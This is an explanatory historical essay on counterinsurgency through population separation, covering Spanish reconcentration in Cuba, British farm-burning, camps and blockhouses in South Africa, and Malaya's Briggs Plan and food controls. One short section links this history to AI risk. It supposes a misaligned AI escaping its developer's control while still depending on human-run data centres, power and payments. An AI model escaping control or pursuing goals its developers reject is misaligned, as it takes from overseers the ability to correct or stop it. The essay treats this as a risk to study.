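# Counterinsurgency by separating insurgents from the populations they depend on

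## What insurgents need from civilians, and how governments try to withhold it

In an insurgency, an armed movement fights a government from among or near civilians, usually with fewer soldiers and poorer weapons. Insurgents mostly avoid open battle. They ambush patrols and raid police posts, then disappear into villages, forest or crowded streets. Counterinsurgency covers the military, police and political measures a government uses to defeat them.

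Insurgents often lack the treasury, depots and conscription that sustain a regular army, so they rely mainly on the people who live nearby. In *Population Resettlement in War*, the political scientist Yuri Zhukov (2013) lists revenue, manpower, supplies and intelligence as what any side in a civil war must keep drawing from the population. Mao Zedong compared guerrillas living among the people to fish in water, and soldiers have since described cutting insurgents off from civilians as "draining the sea". Separation here means any measure meant to stop civilians and insurgents from exchanging food, money, recruits, shelter or information.

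In many wars, rebels have sources of support besides the local population, although Zhukov assumes they rely on it almost exclusively. In *Supplemental Materials for "Population Displacement Strategies in Civil War"*, the political scientist Adam Lichtenheld records outside support for the rebels in 54 percent of 160 civil wars between 1945 and 2008. Rebels with a friendly government across the border can keep fighting after they lose the villages.

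### The five flows

Food is the bulkiest thing insurgents need. A band of a hundred fighters, each eating half a kilo of rice a day, needs about a tonne and a half a month, which somebody has to grow, sell and carry past government soldiers. Without stores, the band goes hungry within days, though buried rice and a garden in the jungle may let it hold out for months.

Insurgents collect money from shopkeepers, farmers, plantations and mines, some of it given willingly and some extorted. They spend it on weapons, medicine, bribes and support for fighters' families. Money can be stored longer than rice, so a movement with savings might not feel the loss of this income for several months.

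The loss of recruits takes the longest to have an effect. A movement that loses 5 percent of its fighters each month and replaces none still has more than half its strength after a year. Cutting off recruits therefore does little unless the government is also killing, capturing or tempting away the fighters already in the field.

Shelter includes a house to sleep in, a room for the wounded, a place to hide rifles and a crowd to blend into. How soon insurgents need to replace lost shelter depends on the terrain. On an open plain or in a city, they may need another hiding place the same night. In mountains or thick forest, they can camp for years, though this harms their health somewhat and keeps them farther from their targets.

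Insurgents need a steady supply of information from civilians because it goes out of date quickly. Villagers tell them which path a patrol took and who has been talking to the police, and much of that is worthless by the next day. A band that loses its informants can walk into an ambush within hours. Villagers who could warn the insurgents could also warn the government, and they are more likely to do so if they think the insurgents can no longer reach them.

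These intervals are rough inferences from how long each resource lasts, not measurements, and a large store of rice would change their order. They matter because delay gives insurgents time for substitution, which means switching to a new source when an old one fails. A government that cuts off only money or recruits gives them a lot of time to do this.

### The identification problem

A government usually does not know exactly who is supplying the insurgents. If it did, it could arrest the shopkeeper who sold the rice and the boy who carried it, and would have little reason to move a whole village. Insurgents seldom wear uniforms near the people they live among, while soldiers do, and the soldiers often come from another region and may not speak the local language. The people who could point out the insurgents have good reason to keep quiet, because insurgents kill informers. The difficulty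 of telling insurgents and their helpers from other civilians is called the identification problem.

Punishment can backfire when soldiers cannot tell who is helping the insurgents. If 300 of the 10,000 people in a valley are helpers and soldiers detain 1,000 people at random, they will pick up about 30 helpers and 970 others, and leave about 270 helpers free. The operation's selectivity, the share of its violence that falls on actual opponents, is 3 percent. Villagers learn that staying out of the war does not protect them. The insurgents know the valley better and punish more accurately, so they may now look like the safer side to join. Zhukov argues that a government in this position must either use overwhelming force or risk driving people to the rebels.

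Relocation avoids the need to identify supporters. If the army moves all 10,000 people behind a fence, the 300 can no longer easily hand over rice. Zhukov borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between coercion, which threatens people so that they choose to stop helping, and brute force, which takes the choice away. Relocation is brute force, and it takes homes and fields from 9,700 other people in order to restrain the 300.

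The cases fit this account. In Lichtenheld's data, forced relocation was the government's main form of displacement in 47 of 91 irregular wars (those the rebels began with guerrilla tactics), but in only 3 of 51 conventional wars. Other differences between the two kinds of war may explain some of the gap, since guerrilla wars tend to be rural and have no front line for civilians to flee behind. Lichtenheld also argues that relocation can help with identification, because the army comes to treat anyone who stays behind as a suspect.

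### The tools

Lichtenheld sorts wartime displacement into three types, largely by destination. One type is forced relocation, in which the government moves people towards itself, into camps, guarded villages or towns inside or near the conflict zone. Guatemala's army did this with its "model villages" in the war that began in 1978. Another is depopulation, which empties an area, commonly by shelling or bombing, with little or no provision for where people go. Lichtenheld's examples include both of Russia's wars in Chechnya.

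The remaining type is the permanent expulsion of a political, ethnic or religious group, which Lichtenheld calls cleansing. Lichtenheld classes Iraq's removal of Kurds under Saddam Hussein as cleansing because the army moved people far from the war zone and the government brought in Arabs to take their place. The case also resembles forced relocation, since the government housed many of the Kurds in centres it had built for them.

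Deportation sends people out of the country or to a remote possession. Zhukov's *Population Resettlement in War Online Appendix* (2013) lists France's deportation of Algerians to the Pacific after the Kabyle revolt of 1871. It also lists a narrower case, Israel's deportation of selected Palestinians to Lebanon between 1987 and 1993. Selective deportation requires a government to be able to identify the individuals it wants to remove.

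Other tools leave people where they are, or take over once the move is complete:

- Food control covers rationing, searches at the village gate and bans on carrying food outside. It aims at the one flow that is hard to hide under a shirt.
- Registration and passes give each resident an identity card, each household a list of its members and each traveller a permit. Soldiers at a checkpoint can then pick out a stranger, so this is the tool that bears most directly on the identification problem.
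- Barriers are fences, ditches, minefields and lines of small forts. Around a village they force traffic through a gate. Along a border they obstruct external support, which relocation does not touch.

Governments rarely use one of these measures alone because each leaves gaps. People can smuggle rice out of a fenced village if nobody searches them, and guards cannot tell a resident from a visiting insurgent without a register of residents.

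### How common the practice is

Zhukov counts resettlement in at least 90 of 307 counterinsurgency campaigns since 1816, or 29 percent. Of those 90 campaigns, 55 came after the Second World War. Democracies and autocracies used resettlement in about equal numbers. Lichtenheld's figure is much higher. In a later version of his dataset, combatants deliberately uprooted civilians in 64 percent of 166 major civil wars from 1945 to 2017.

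Much of the gap comes from what each man counted. Zhukov's list covers campaigns large and small, going back to the Napoleonic period. Lichtenheld included only wars since 1945, and the published rules for his earlier version require at least 1,000 battle deaths in a single year. He chose that threshold because he thought combatants were unlikely to consider displacing people in smaller conflicts, so it raises the percentage. His 64 percent also includes displacement by rebels. Counting only displacement by governments, the figure is 60 percent, or 100 of the 166 wars.

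Lichtenheld argues that Zhukov's sourcing is unclear and that his list omits 40 cases between 1945 and 2006. The list is also broader than the word "resettlement" suggests. Of the 90 entries in Zhukov's appendix, 39 are labeled scorched earth, ethnic cleansing, Indian reservations or forcible refugee return. The United States has the most conflicts, with 13, of which 11 are labeled Indian reservations. The war in South Vietnam appears as three entries because the underlying list separates the phases of the war and the governments that fought it.

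Zhukov and Lichtenheld sometimes classify the same war differently. Zhukov describes the Soviet campaign in Ukraine as relocation to special settlements, while Lichtenheld calls it cleansing. For Sierra Leone, Zhukov lists strategic hamlets, but Lichtenheld's team found no reliable evidence that the government had relocated or expelled anyone.

Lichtenheld's breakdown comes closer than either headline figure to measuring how often governments have gathered civilians into places they control. Forced relocation occurred in 55 percent of the 100 wars in which governments displaced people, or about a third of all major civil wars since 1945. That share is close to Zhukov's, but largely by coincidence.

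### What the law now provides

Zhukov writes that resettlement is a war crime under Protocol II of the Geneva Convention, but leaves out the exceptions that most governments would rely on.

States adopted Additional Protocol II in June 1977, after the campaigns in Cuba, Malaya, Kenya, Algeria and South Vietnam had ended. Article 17 of the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1977 Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), covers displacement. Its first paragraph forbids anyone to order the displacement of civilians because of the conflict unless the safety of those civilians or "imperative military reasons" require it. Authorities who displace civilians under either exception must take "all possible measures" so that people are received in satisfactory conditions of shelter, hygiene, health, safety and nutrition. The second paragraph separately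 forbids compelling civilians to leave "their own territory" for reasons connected with the conflict, and it has no exceptions. The article does not define "their own territory", but the phrase most naturally means the country.

A relocation can break Article 17 in two ways. The government may have had no sufficient reason to order it, or it may have had one but put people in a camp without clean water. A relocation that passes both tests is lawful under this article, even if it makes the people who have to move miserable.

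The phrase "imperative military reasons" matters a great deal, but the Protocol does not define it. *Customary IHL* (2018), a copy of commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives clearing a combat zone as an example, and limits the exception to as long as the conditions that justify it last. Camps that stay open for years are hard to reconcile with that limit. The commentary leaves open whether cutting insurgents off from their food is a sufficient reason on its own, though governments will generally claim that it is.

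Article 1 also limits the Protocol to conflicts where organised rebels, under responsible command, control enough territory to carry out sustained military operations. Insurgents who hold no ground and live scattered through the villages may not meet that threshold, yet they are the hardest for a government to tell apart from civilians. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, helps to fill the gap. ICRC's *Internally Displaced Persons and IHL* gives the same ban, with the same two exceptions, for both international and internal wars.

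Article 14 prohibits starving civilians as a method of combat, including by destroying or removing crops, livestock and food stores. Under that wording, a government may search for smuggled rice at a gate, provided the villagers have enough to eat, but may not burn their fields to starve them out. Article 4 prohibits collective punishments, which rules out destroying a village because some of its people fed the insurgents. Article 17 does not clearly cover driving people out by shelling, since there may be no order to leave, but Article 13 forbids attacks on civilians in any case.

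None of the Protocol's 28 articles creates a war crime. The 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court later made it a war crime in internal wars to order the displacement of civilians for reasons related to the conflict, with the same two exceptions. Zhukov's observation that governments kept displacing civilians, in at least 25 civil conflicts after 1977, is better supported.

### The connection with AI risk

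People who study the risks of artificial intelligence can learn from this history. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system escaped its developer's control, it might for a time still depend on services that humans run, such as data centres, power stations, payment systems and hardware repair. Separation works by exploiting an opponent's dependence, so it is useful to know how well governments have managed to withhold what insurgents needed, and what those governments did to bystanders in the attempt. An opponent that comes to need people less is harder to defeat in this way.

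## Cuba and South Africa, 1896 to 1902: camps, burned farms and blockhouses

By January 1896, Cubans fighting for independence from Spain had carried their war from the east of the island into the far west. Spain's prime minister, Antonio Cánovas del Castillo, sent a new captain general, Valeriano Weyler, with more troops, hundreds of guns, and boats to patrol the coast. Weyler tried to cut off the insurgents' supplies mainly through *reconcentración*, the forced relocation of country people into garrisoned towns.

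### Weyler's orders

According to the historian Francisco Pérez Guzmán's *Los efectos de la Reconcentración (1896-98) en la sociedad cubana* (1998), Spain hoped that emptying the farms would deprive the insurgents of food, informants and young recruits. It also hoped that their cavalry would be unable to replace horses lost in battle.

Weyler issued his first order on 16 February 1896, for the centre and east of the island, but the army did not enforce it strictly until late that year. His second order, dated 21 October, covered the western province of Pinar del Río, and he later extended it to Havana, Matanzas and Santa Clara. It gave everyone living outside a town's fortifications eight days to move inside, after which the authorities would treat anyone in open country as a rebel. The order also banned people from taking food out of a town without military permission and required owners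 to bring their cattle in. This was a crude answer to the identification problem, because soldiers could treat a farmer as a rebel based on his location without finding out what he had done.

In Cuba, both armies stripped the land outside the towns. Spanish troops wrecked the farms and burned the houses of people they suspected of helping the insurgents. The insurgents took cattle and maize, and burned cane fields and tobacco to damage the colony's economy.

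Spain also relied on *trochas*, fortified lines that ran from coast to coast. One crossed the neck of land between Mariel and Majana, west of Havana, and closed off Pinar del Río. A longer one crossed the middle of the island between Júcaro and Morón. Their garrisons tried to stop insurgent columns from moving between provinces, so that the army could clear one part of Cuba at a time.

### Inside the towns

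Pérez Guzmán examined about 3,400 death certificates from Güira de Melena, a farming municipality in Havana province that had supplied the capital with plantains, potatoes and cassava. Early in 1897, soldiers and pro-Spanish irregulars brought in families from the surrounding districts, with their belongings on carts. The first arrivals were housed in barracks. Later ones moved into abandoned buildings, built palm huts or slept in the open. The families found little work except on roads, forts and the plots around the town, so many returned to the abandoned farms to gather food they could sell. People cutting cane on an empty farm could run into insurgents doing the same, which was the kind of contact the policy was meant to prevent.

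Güira de Melena recorded 286 deaths in 1893, the last year before the war for which its registers survive, 1,444 in 1897 and 1,380 in 1898. Only 12 of the death certificates from 1897 and 1898 were for people killed in action. The main causes of death in 1897 were intestinal infections, tuberculosis, malaria and smallpox, and 38 percent of the dead were young children. The town's defences made the malaria worse because mosquitoes bred in the waste water that collected in the ditches. The central government sent very little help, and the council had to pay for forts and officers' lodgings out of a shrinking income.

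Deaths began to fall after Spain replaced Weyler with Ramón Blanco in the autumn of 1897. Blanco set up local relief committees, and food arrived from the United States. Monthly deaths in Güira de Melena fell from 156 in November 1897 to 85 in April 1898. Then the United States went to war with Spain and blockaded the island. Monthly deaths in Güira de Melena rose again, reaching 222 in September, after the fighting had ended.

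Estimates of the deaths across Cuba run from 150,000 to 500,000. The Belgian remembrance association Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2025) gives historians' range as 150,000 to 400,000, including indirect deaths. Pérez Guzmán reports figures of 250,000, 300,000 and 500,000, and thinks nobody will ever know the true number. Towns buried hundreds of people in common graves without registering them. Fortified sugar estates often did not report the deaths of relocated workers. Death certificates do not always record whether the person had been relocated.

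The estimates also depend on whom they include. Poor townspeople who had lived by farm work died of the same hunger and infections as the people from the countryside. Deaths during the American blockade are even harder to attribute, since the blockade cut off food from people whom Weyler had already made destitute. Comparing censuses does not resolve these problems, because so many Cubans moved. Güira de Melena had 2,827 more inhabitants in 1899 than in 1887, so from the census alone it would appear to have come through the war fairly well.

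### Spain's gain and its political cost

Weyler did not defeat the insurgents. Early in 1898, more than a year after the October order, they were still fighting small actions in the west and attacking towns and military trains. Pérez Guzmán lists the failure to pacify the island among the reasons for Weyler's removal.

Reconcentration may still have hurt the insurgents. In a book review, the historian John Lawrence Tone rejects the old view that it merely made enemies for Spain and that the trochas achieved nothing of strategic value. The insurgents had marched the length of Cuba in 1895 and 1896, but two years later those in the west were mostly fighting skirmishes. That is roughly what one would expect of an army short of food and horses, though Spain had also sent many more soldiers. Because Blanco relaxed the policy, we can't know whether another year of it would have defeated the insurgents.

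Tone argues that the policy failed politically because it helped to turn Spaniards against the war and Americans against Spain. Fitzhugh Lee, the American consul general in Havana, forwarded to Washington an eyewitness account of 460 women and children lying in heaps on the ground, some dying and some already dead (reproduced by Historical Thinking Matters). American newspapers printed many such stories, some true and some invented. Pérez Guzmán adds that the American government found the camps useful as a justification for an intervention it was already considering. The explosion that sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour in February 1898 also pushed the two countries towards war. Reconcentration was therefore only one of several causes of the intervention, which cost Spain the island within months despite any gains Weyler had made against the insurgents.

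### Farms and camps in South Africa

Britain went to war in October 1899 with the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, two republics run by Boers, the descendants of mainly Dutch settlers. By June 1900 British troops held both capitals. The Boers had already decided in March to stop defending fixed positions and instead raid railways and supply columns in small mounted units called commandos.

The commandos got food, fodder, nursing and news of British movements from the farms. Lord Roberts, the British commander, began burning those farms, and Lord Kitchener, who succeeded him in November 1900, burned far more. Wessels (2011), in *Boer Guerrilla and British Counter-Guerrilla Operations in South Africa, 1899 to 1902*, estimates that the army destroyed about 30,000 white farmsteads. With the houses of Black farm workers, the total exceeds 100,000 homes. The army also wholly or partly destroyed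 more than 40 towns and villages.

Wessels considers the farms legitimate military targets because they supplied the commandos, but this is too generous to the way the British chose them. In June 1900 Roberts announced that his troops would burn the houses near any stretch of railway that the Boers attacked, without checking what the owners had done.

The army put the people it had made homeless into camps, the first of them at Mafeking in about July 1900. It kept white and Black civilians apart. Wessels gives these figures:

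| | Camps for white civilians | Camps for Black civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of camps | At least 34, perhaps 47 | 66 |
| Inmates | About 145,000 | About 140,000 |
| Deaths | At least 31,000 | At least 23,000, possibly more than 31,000 |
| Share who died | About 21 percent | At least 16 percent |

Other counts of white deaths range from 25,000 to 28,000. By Wessels's figures, at least 54,000 people died in the camps, while the Boers never had more than 47,000 fighters in the field at once. He attributes the deaths to neglect and bad administration and says the army never intended them.

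In Britain the camps became a scandal. The welfare campaigner Emily Hobhouse visited several of them and published a report in June 1901, and the leader of the Liberal opposition, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, accused the government of using "methods of barbarism". The government sent a commission of women to inspect the camps and transferred the camps from military to civilian control, after which the death rate fell. The government continued the war, and Wessels thinks Kitchener's progress against the commandos eventually won over the public.

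The Boers had plenty of sympathy abroad but almost no material help. Their envoys asked for support in the Netherlands, France, Germany, Russia and the United States and got none. Britain's navy also made intervention much riskier than it had been in Cuba. The political scientist Alexander Downes argues that such harsh measures worked largely because the Boers were isolated and their population was small.

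### Blockhouses and drives

The commandos could still ride elsewhere after farms were burned. Roberts had built a few forts to guard bridges and railway junctions, and Kitchener expanded them into a network of about 8,000 blockhouses and other posts. Most stood along the railways, but some lines of blockhouses crossed open country and divided it into large enclosures.

The later blockhouses were cheap and quick to put up. The Heritage Portal's *Types of Blockhouses in South Africa* describes how Major Spring Rice of the Royal Engineers designed an octagonal and then a round model in corrugated iron. Army workshops made them as kits, which went to the site by train and ox-wagon. Infantrymen assembled each one and surrounded it with a trench and barbed wire. Some 60,000 men manned the system, 25,000 of them Black or of mixed race.

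Kitchener used the lines as barriers in "drives", in which columns of mounted troops swept across an enclosure and tried to pin a commando against the wire while armoured trains patrolled the railway side. Between November 1900 and the end of the war, he increased the number of mobile columns from 38 to more than 70.

The drives trapped disappointingly few commandos whole. Wessels finds that most fighters whom the columns pushed against a line got across unhurt, including Christiaan de Wet, the Free State commander whom Kitchener most wanted to catch. But the commandos lost men and horses each time, and some who escaped became discouraged and surrendered.

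### What the Boer leaders said about food

In May 1902, sixty delegates from the commandos met at Vereeniging, south of Johannesburg, to decide whether to go on fighting. *Vereeniging* includes the minutes of the first day, which contain reports on supplies from one district after another.

Louis Botha, who commanded the Transvaal forces, reported that several districts in the east had no grain and could feed a commando for another month at most. South of the railway in Middelburg, he said, the only animals left for slaughter were 36 goats. Nearly a third of his 10,816 men had no horse, and the remaining horses were too weak for a long march.

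Other leaders said they could continue. C. F. Beyers reported enough food in the far north to support the fighters of both republics for a year, although the British were buying up grain there at ten shillings a bag and taking it away. This denied food to the commandos without putting anyone in a camp. C. C. Froneman and G. C. F. Badenhorst, both from the Free State, thought they could last another year, partly by taking cattle from the British. Badenhorst said he had once captured 1,500. Koos de la Rey said food had been short in the western Transvaal for a year, but nobody had gone hungry because men without food took it from the enemy.

 

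The Boers used captured supplies as a substitute, and this worked for ammunition too. De Wet said that his men had at one time come to him with empty bandoliers, but that cartridges had been pouring in since September. Capturing supplies depended on winning fights, however, and Boer victories drew a British response. According to De la Rey's own account in *Vereeniging and Peace*, after his victories early in 1902 the British sent about 40,000 mounted troops against him and took all his cattle.

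Botha and De Wet also had reason to slant their reports, since Botha wanted peace and De Wet wanted to fight on. Even so, De Wet told the meeting he believed every word about conditions in the worst districts. One delegate, B. H. Breytenbach, counted at least 11 commandos that could not continue. Hunger was therefore real, but worse in some districts than in others. It mattered to the stronger commandos because they doubted they could carry on alone.

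### What they said about families

One old criticism of the camps is that they helped the commandos, because Britain fed and protected their families for them. Botha's report gives this some support. About 2,540 families were still living in the open in the Transvaal, roughly one for every four fighters, and he named their upkeep as one of his greatest difficulties, alongside food and horses. Two Free State leaders from devastated districts, George Brand and T. K. Nieuwoudt, had only a dozen women between them to look after, and both thought they could hold out for another year. Kitchener may have recognized the problem, since he told his columns in December 1901 to stop bringing families in, though the outcry over deaths in the camps gave him another reason.

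Yet the camps also gave the delegates a reason to stop fighting. H. S. Grobler said the enemy was using the families to force a surrender. H. J. Bosman, the magistrate of Wakkerstroom, asked the meeting to think of the women and children in the camps. De la Rey valued the British terms partly because they required the government to feed the families.

 

The delegates accepted the British terms by 54 votes to six. Their resolution listed the destruction of farms and food as its first reason and the suffering in the camps as its second. The camps probably freed some commandos to keep fighting in 1901, but by May 1902 the camp deaths had become an argument for peace.

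### What the barriers added

Moving civilians cut off the supplies they had given the commandos, but mounted commandos could still ride to food that remained in other districts. The blockhouses made this harder. Botha said there was plenty of maize around Boksburg and Springs, but that the blockhouses had "squeezed out" his men from the area. In the Free State, A. M. Prinsloo had cattle to spare but could not move them past the blockhouse lines to districts that needed them.

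Boer fighters could still get through the lines, as De Wet's escapes show, and another Free State commander had restocked the Heilbron district from Bethlehem. But each crossing took time and tired the horses. Botha's men had to cross so often that a fortnight could pass before a husband got back to his family. Kitchener's lines divided the interior and hindered fighters who were already there, whereas France later built its barrier in Algeria along the border to keep out help from abroad.

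The barriers also helped the columns wear the commandos down. Botha reported that his forces had shrunk by 6,084 men since the previous June, and that the British had captured most of them. Clearing farms could leave the commandos hungry, but mounted troops still had to catch them, helped by wire that slowed their escape.

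## Malaya: how the Briggs Plan and food control worked

British officials in Malaya relocated about half a million people, far more than Kitchener's army had put into camps in South Africa, but without a wave of deaths like that of 1901. They also controlled food inside the settlements much more tightly than Weyler or Kitchener had, regulating what shopkeepers could stock and, in a few places, where families could cook their rice.

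In 1948 Malaya was a British-run federation of eleven states and settlements with about five million people. Its rubber and tin earned a large share of the dollars that Britain and its colonies needed. In June the government declared an Emergency after communists began killing planters, labour contractors and strike-breakers. Emergency powers let it detain people without trial, deport them, and decide where they lived and what food they could carry. The Emergency lasted until July 1960, three years after independence.

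### Who supplied the insurgents

The Malayan Communist Party, founded in 1930, drew nearly all its members from the country's Chinese minority. During the Second World War it led the main resistance to the Japanese occupation, and British aircraft dropped arms and supplies to its fighters. Komer (1972), in *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect*, thinks much of this equipment was hidden for later use. In 1948 many of the veterans returned to the forest. The party's armed wing peaked at 7,000 to 8,000 fighters in the early 1950s.

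The party's civilian supply network, the Min Yuen ("people's organisation"), collected food, money and information for the insurgents. Nobody knew how large it was. The army and police put it at between 15,000 and 25,000 people at different times, while one contemporary writer estimated 500,000 including sympathisers, which Komer considers far too high. Its members worked in small cells and knew little about other cells, so an arrest rarely exposed many members.

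Many members of the Min Yuen lived among the "squatters", about half a million Chinese who farmed without legal title, mostly along the edge of the jungle. Few squatters ever saw an official. Insurgents could come out of the jungle, collect rice and news, and return within the hour. But even if every active member of the Min Yuen had been a squatter, they would have made up no more than one in twenty squatters.

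In May 1950 John Strachey, Britain's war minister, sent his colleagues a note on a captured party pamphlet (reprinted in Stockwell 1995, *Malaya*). According to Strachey, the party admitted that its army depended on rural workers for food and on captured government stocks for ammunition. He concluded that the army could not exist if the government completely controlled the squatters or won them over. He also warned against punishing them indiscriminately, because the party claimed that such measures were driving them to support it.

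Strachey saw little sign of direct help from Russia or China, and Komer says the insurgents had no outside aid. That made Malaya a favourable place to try separation. Hunger had hurt the insurgents even before large-scale resettlement began. In 1949 the party sent a force from Perak into the northern state of Kelantan to help set up a base, but the force needed more food than it could get and soon had to shrink.

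### The plan of May 1950

Lieutenant-General Sir Harold Briggs arrived in the spring of 1950 as director of operations, a new post with authority over the whole campaign. His plan, dated 24 May, appears in full in Stockwell's collection. Briggs believed that the Min Yuen survived because people did not trust the government to protect them from it, so he wanted to begin where people lived. Police posts, roads and more district officers would make residents feel safe enough to talk, and the police would use what they learned to break up the Min Yuen. The insurgents in the jungle would then run short of food and news and have to come out and attack on ground the government had prepared.

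Briggs divided the army between two jobs. Some troops would stay in each state to guard places the police could not cover. Others would form striking forces to dominate the jungle within about five hours' journey of any likely source of food, roughly as far as a carrier could walk and return in a day.

Joint committees ran the campaign. Each state's committee included its Malay chief minister, the British adviser, the chief police officer and the senior army commander. Districts had similar committees, and a Federal War Council under Briggs set policy and allocated resources. Relocation needed this arrangement because the army had the troops, the police had to staff new posts, and the state governments controlled the land. Before Briggs arrived, a committee had produced proposals and regulations but few settlements. Komer attributes this partly to Malay-dominated state governments, which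 did not want to give Chinese squatters land reserved for Malays.

The plan also provided for a mandatory death sentence, from 1 June 1950, for anyone convicted of carrying food or collecting money for the insurgents. This was severe because Briggs blamed extortion and terror for much of the Min Yuen's hold on people, so some of those who faced execution had presumably acted under threat.

Briggs planned to clear the country from south to north. Operations would start in Johore on 1 June and in Negri Sembilan on 1 August. He expected to clear Johore by November, and Selangor and southern Pahang by April 1951, though he admitted the April date might be optimistic.

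Hack (2021), in *The Briggs Plan*, finds that the plan to clear one area after another was "going nowhere" in late 1951. The operations were too short, and none covered a communist committee's whole district, so the party regrew after the troops left. In October 1951 the insurgents killed the high commissioner, Sir Henry Gurney. Historians still dispute whether the plan decided the war or whether other causes mattered more, such as the Korean War boom in rubber prices and the leadership of Gurney's successor, General Sir Gerald Templer. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* covers the competing interpretations.

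### Moving the squatters

Resettlement kept much closer to schedule. A district committee planned each move, obtained the state's approval and acquired the land in advance, but gave the squatters no warning. The military historian Edgar O'Ballance, quoted in BiblioAsia's *Civilians in the Crossfire*, thought they would otherwise have fled into the jungle. Soldiers and police surrounded the area before dawn, then loaded each family on to its own truck with its belongings and livestock.

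Officials paid each family compensation on the spot for crops still in the ground and anything else it could not take. They moved people as short a distance as they thought safe, and a family moved more than two miles received a living allowance for five months while it raised new crops. Weyler had made no comparable provision for the Cuban farmers he ordered into the towns. Briggs also wanted each family to have a sixth of an acre for a house and garden, and title to the land it farmed.

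The early moves often fell short of this. Komer says that officials forcibly moved some squatters before they had adequate plans for settling them, and that disputes over land were common. Hack describes several people threatening to resign under the strain of the programme.

The government called the settlements New Villages from 1952. Each was meant to hold about a thousand people behind wire, with a few guarded gates. The geographer Kernial Singh Sandhu, in *The Saga of the “Squatter” in Malaya* (1964), counted 573,000 people in 480 of them. *The Malayan Emergency (1948 – 1960)*, a guide to the conflict by the research project COTCA, gives lower figures. Komer's yearly figures come largely from official reports.

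| Count | Date | Villages | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komer | End of 1950 | 82, some unfinished | 117,000 |
| Komer | End of 1951 | 429 | 395,000 |
| Sandhu | End of 1951 | No figure | 385,000 |
| Komer | End of 1952 | 509 | 462,000 |
| Komer | Whole Emergency | 557 | About 530,000 |
| Sandhu | Whole Emergency | 480 | 573,000 |
| COTCA | Whole Emergency | Over 450 | About 500,000 |

The sources probably disagree on the number of villages because they defined a village differently. Komer's count of 557, from a survey published in 1959, includes 139 Malay villages and leaves out 28 settlements that had already closed. About half of the Chinese and Malay villages in the survey were extensions of existing towns or villages, which another researcher could reasonably have left out. All the sources agree that the government moved roughly a tenth of the population. Komer's and Sandhu's figures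 imply that it had moved between two-thirds and three-quarters of the people it would eventually resettle by the end of 1951, when Briggs had hoped to be almost finished.

Relocating the squatters would have achieved much less if the insurgents could have turned to workers on rubber estates and tin mines instead. In 1951 the government began to regroup 650,000 of these workers, splitting the cost with their employers. Hack puts the number of people moved under the whole plan at over a million, but this includes regrouped workers, who often faced much less upheaval than people who were resettled. Komer explains that the government simply put a fence around workers' housing where it could defend it.

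### Registration, home guards and deportation

By early 1949 the government had registered most of the population and issued identity cards, which became the basis of almost every later control. An insurgent without a valid card could not buy rice in a shop.

Each New Village began with a police post, which protected the residents while a local Home Guard trained. By 1955, Komer says, about a quarter of the villages had taken over their own defence. The government was arming people it had recently moved because some of them might be feeding the insurgents. Arming them freed soldiers for the jungle, but it depended on the guards either fearing the government more than they feared the insurgents or liking it more.

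Deportation came before mass resettlement and was harsher. In 1949 police and troops emptied 16 rural areas under Regulation 17D and sent the inhabitants to detention camps. The government planned to deport many of them to China. It had not solved the problem of identifying the insurgents and their supporters, since it detained whole communities for living where the insurgents were active.

Then the civil war in China closed the ports. When Briggs wrote his plan, about 10,500 detainees and dependants were waiting for ships, and the number was growing by about 350 a month. Officials considered landing people on the Chinese coast without permission and approaching the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Resettlement inside Malaya took over as the main policy partly because it did not need another country's consent.

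Malaya deported more than 30,000 people during the Emergency, nearly all of them Chinese and most of them before the end of 1952. That was more than 1% of its Chinese residents. In 1952 the government extended citizenship to many people born in the country, after which it could expel far fewer Chinese. Mass deportation had given people good reason to fear the government, and Stubbs (1989), in *Hearts and Minds in Guerrilla Warfare*, quotes Chinese community leaders on the need to remove "the fear of Government found in the people's minds and hearts".

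### How food control worked

The insurgents needed very little of Malaya's food. At half a kilo of rice per person a day, 7,500 fighters would have eaten less than four tonnes daily, and half a million squatters 250 tonnes. If 1.5 percent of the squatters' rice had reached the insurgents, it would have fed all of them. The wire around the villages was not enough to keep food in, because villagers had to go out every day to tap rubber or work their fields.

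In June 1951, once enough people lived behind fences, Briggs introduced food and drug controls across the country. State and district committees decided how strictly to apply them. In the areas with the most insurgents, which officials called "black", the controls followed food from the shop to the road:

- Shopkeepers could sell restricted goods only to people with identity cards. They had to record stocks and sales, and inspectors compared the two. In the strictest operations, customers could buy only from the shop where they had registered.
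- Tinned food had to be punctured at the time of sale, so that nobody could store it.
- Households received a fixed ration of certain foods. BiblioAsia describes a limit of one week's supply of rice.
- Police searched people at the village gate. Women searched the female villagers.
- Anyone moving food by road needed a permit, at first from the district office and later from an office in the village. Police checked cars, lorries and trains, and mobile teams made surprise inspections.
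- A curfew closed the village and the roads at night, and soldiers could shoot anyone they found outside.

Most of these rules aimed to limit food storage. In November 1949 the party had ordered its units to build up scattered stores, so that each state could support a larger force even if patrols found many of the dumps. Komer reports that an insurgent could hide only about six to eight weeks' supply without the security forces finding it. With less spare food in each house, the Min Yuen had to collect smaller amounts from more people and make more journeys, and they could meet a patrol on any of them.

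Central cooking took food control further. The government stored all of a village's uncooked rice, and police supervised a communal kitchen where residents collected their meals. Dry rice keeps for months, but cooked rice spoils within a day in Malaya's climate, so a smuggler would have had to deliver it almost daily, and the insurgents would have had to come close enough to collect it. The method was expensive and needed many supervisors. E. H. Adkins, an American adviser whom Komer cites, found that only a few, widely separated villages ever used it.

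Adkins also thought "food denial" was "too strong a word", because food leaked out of even small and tightly controlled places. Reducing the leak could still be worthwhile, because a band that received half its rice had to send men out to look for the rest. The guards' searches also gave villagers an excuse to refuse the insurgents, since they could say, perhaps truthfully, that the guards would find the rice. Hack also includes this "cover" among the aims of Briggs's plan.

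### From intelligence to ambush

After 1952 the security forces concentrated many of these measures in food denial operations, which replaced most of the big jungle sweeps. By July 1953 they had carried out 77 in Negri Sembilan alone. Templer wanted them to focus on the insurgents' supply parties near the jungle edge, where the Min Yuen handed over food. Insurgents who had to guard their supply lines had fewer men for attacks and were easier to find.

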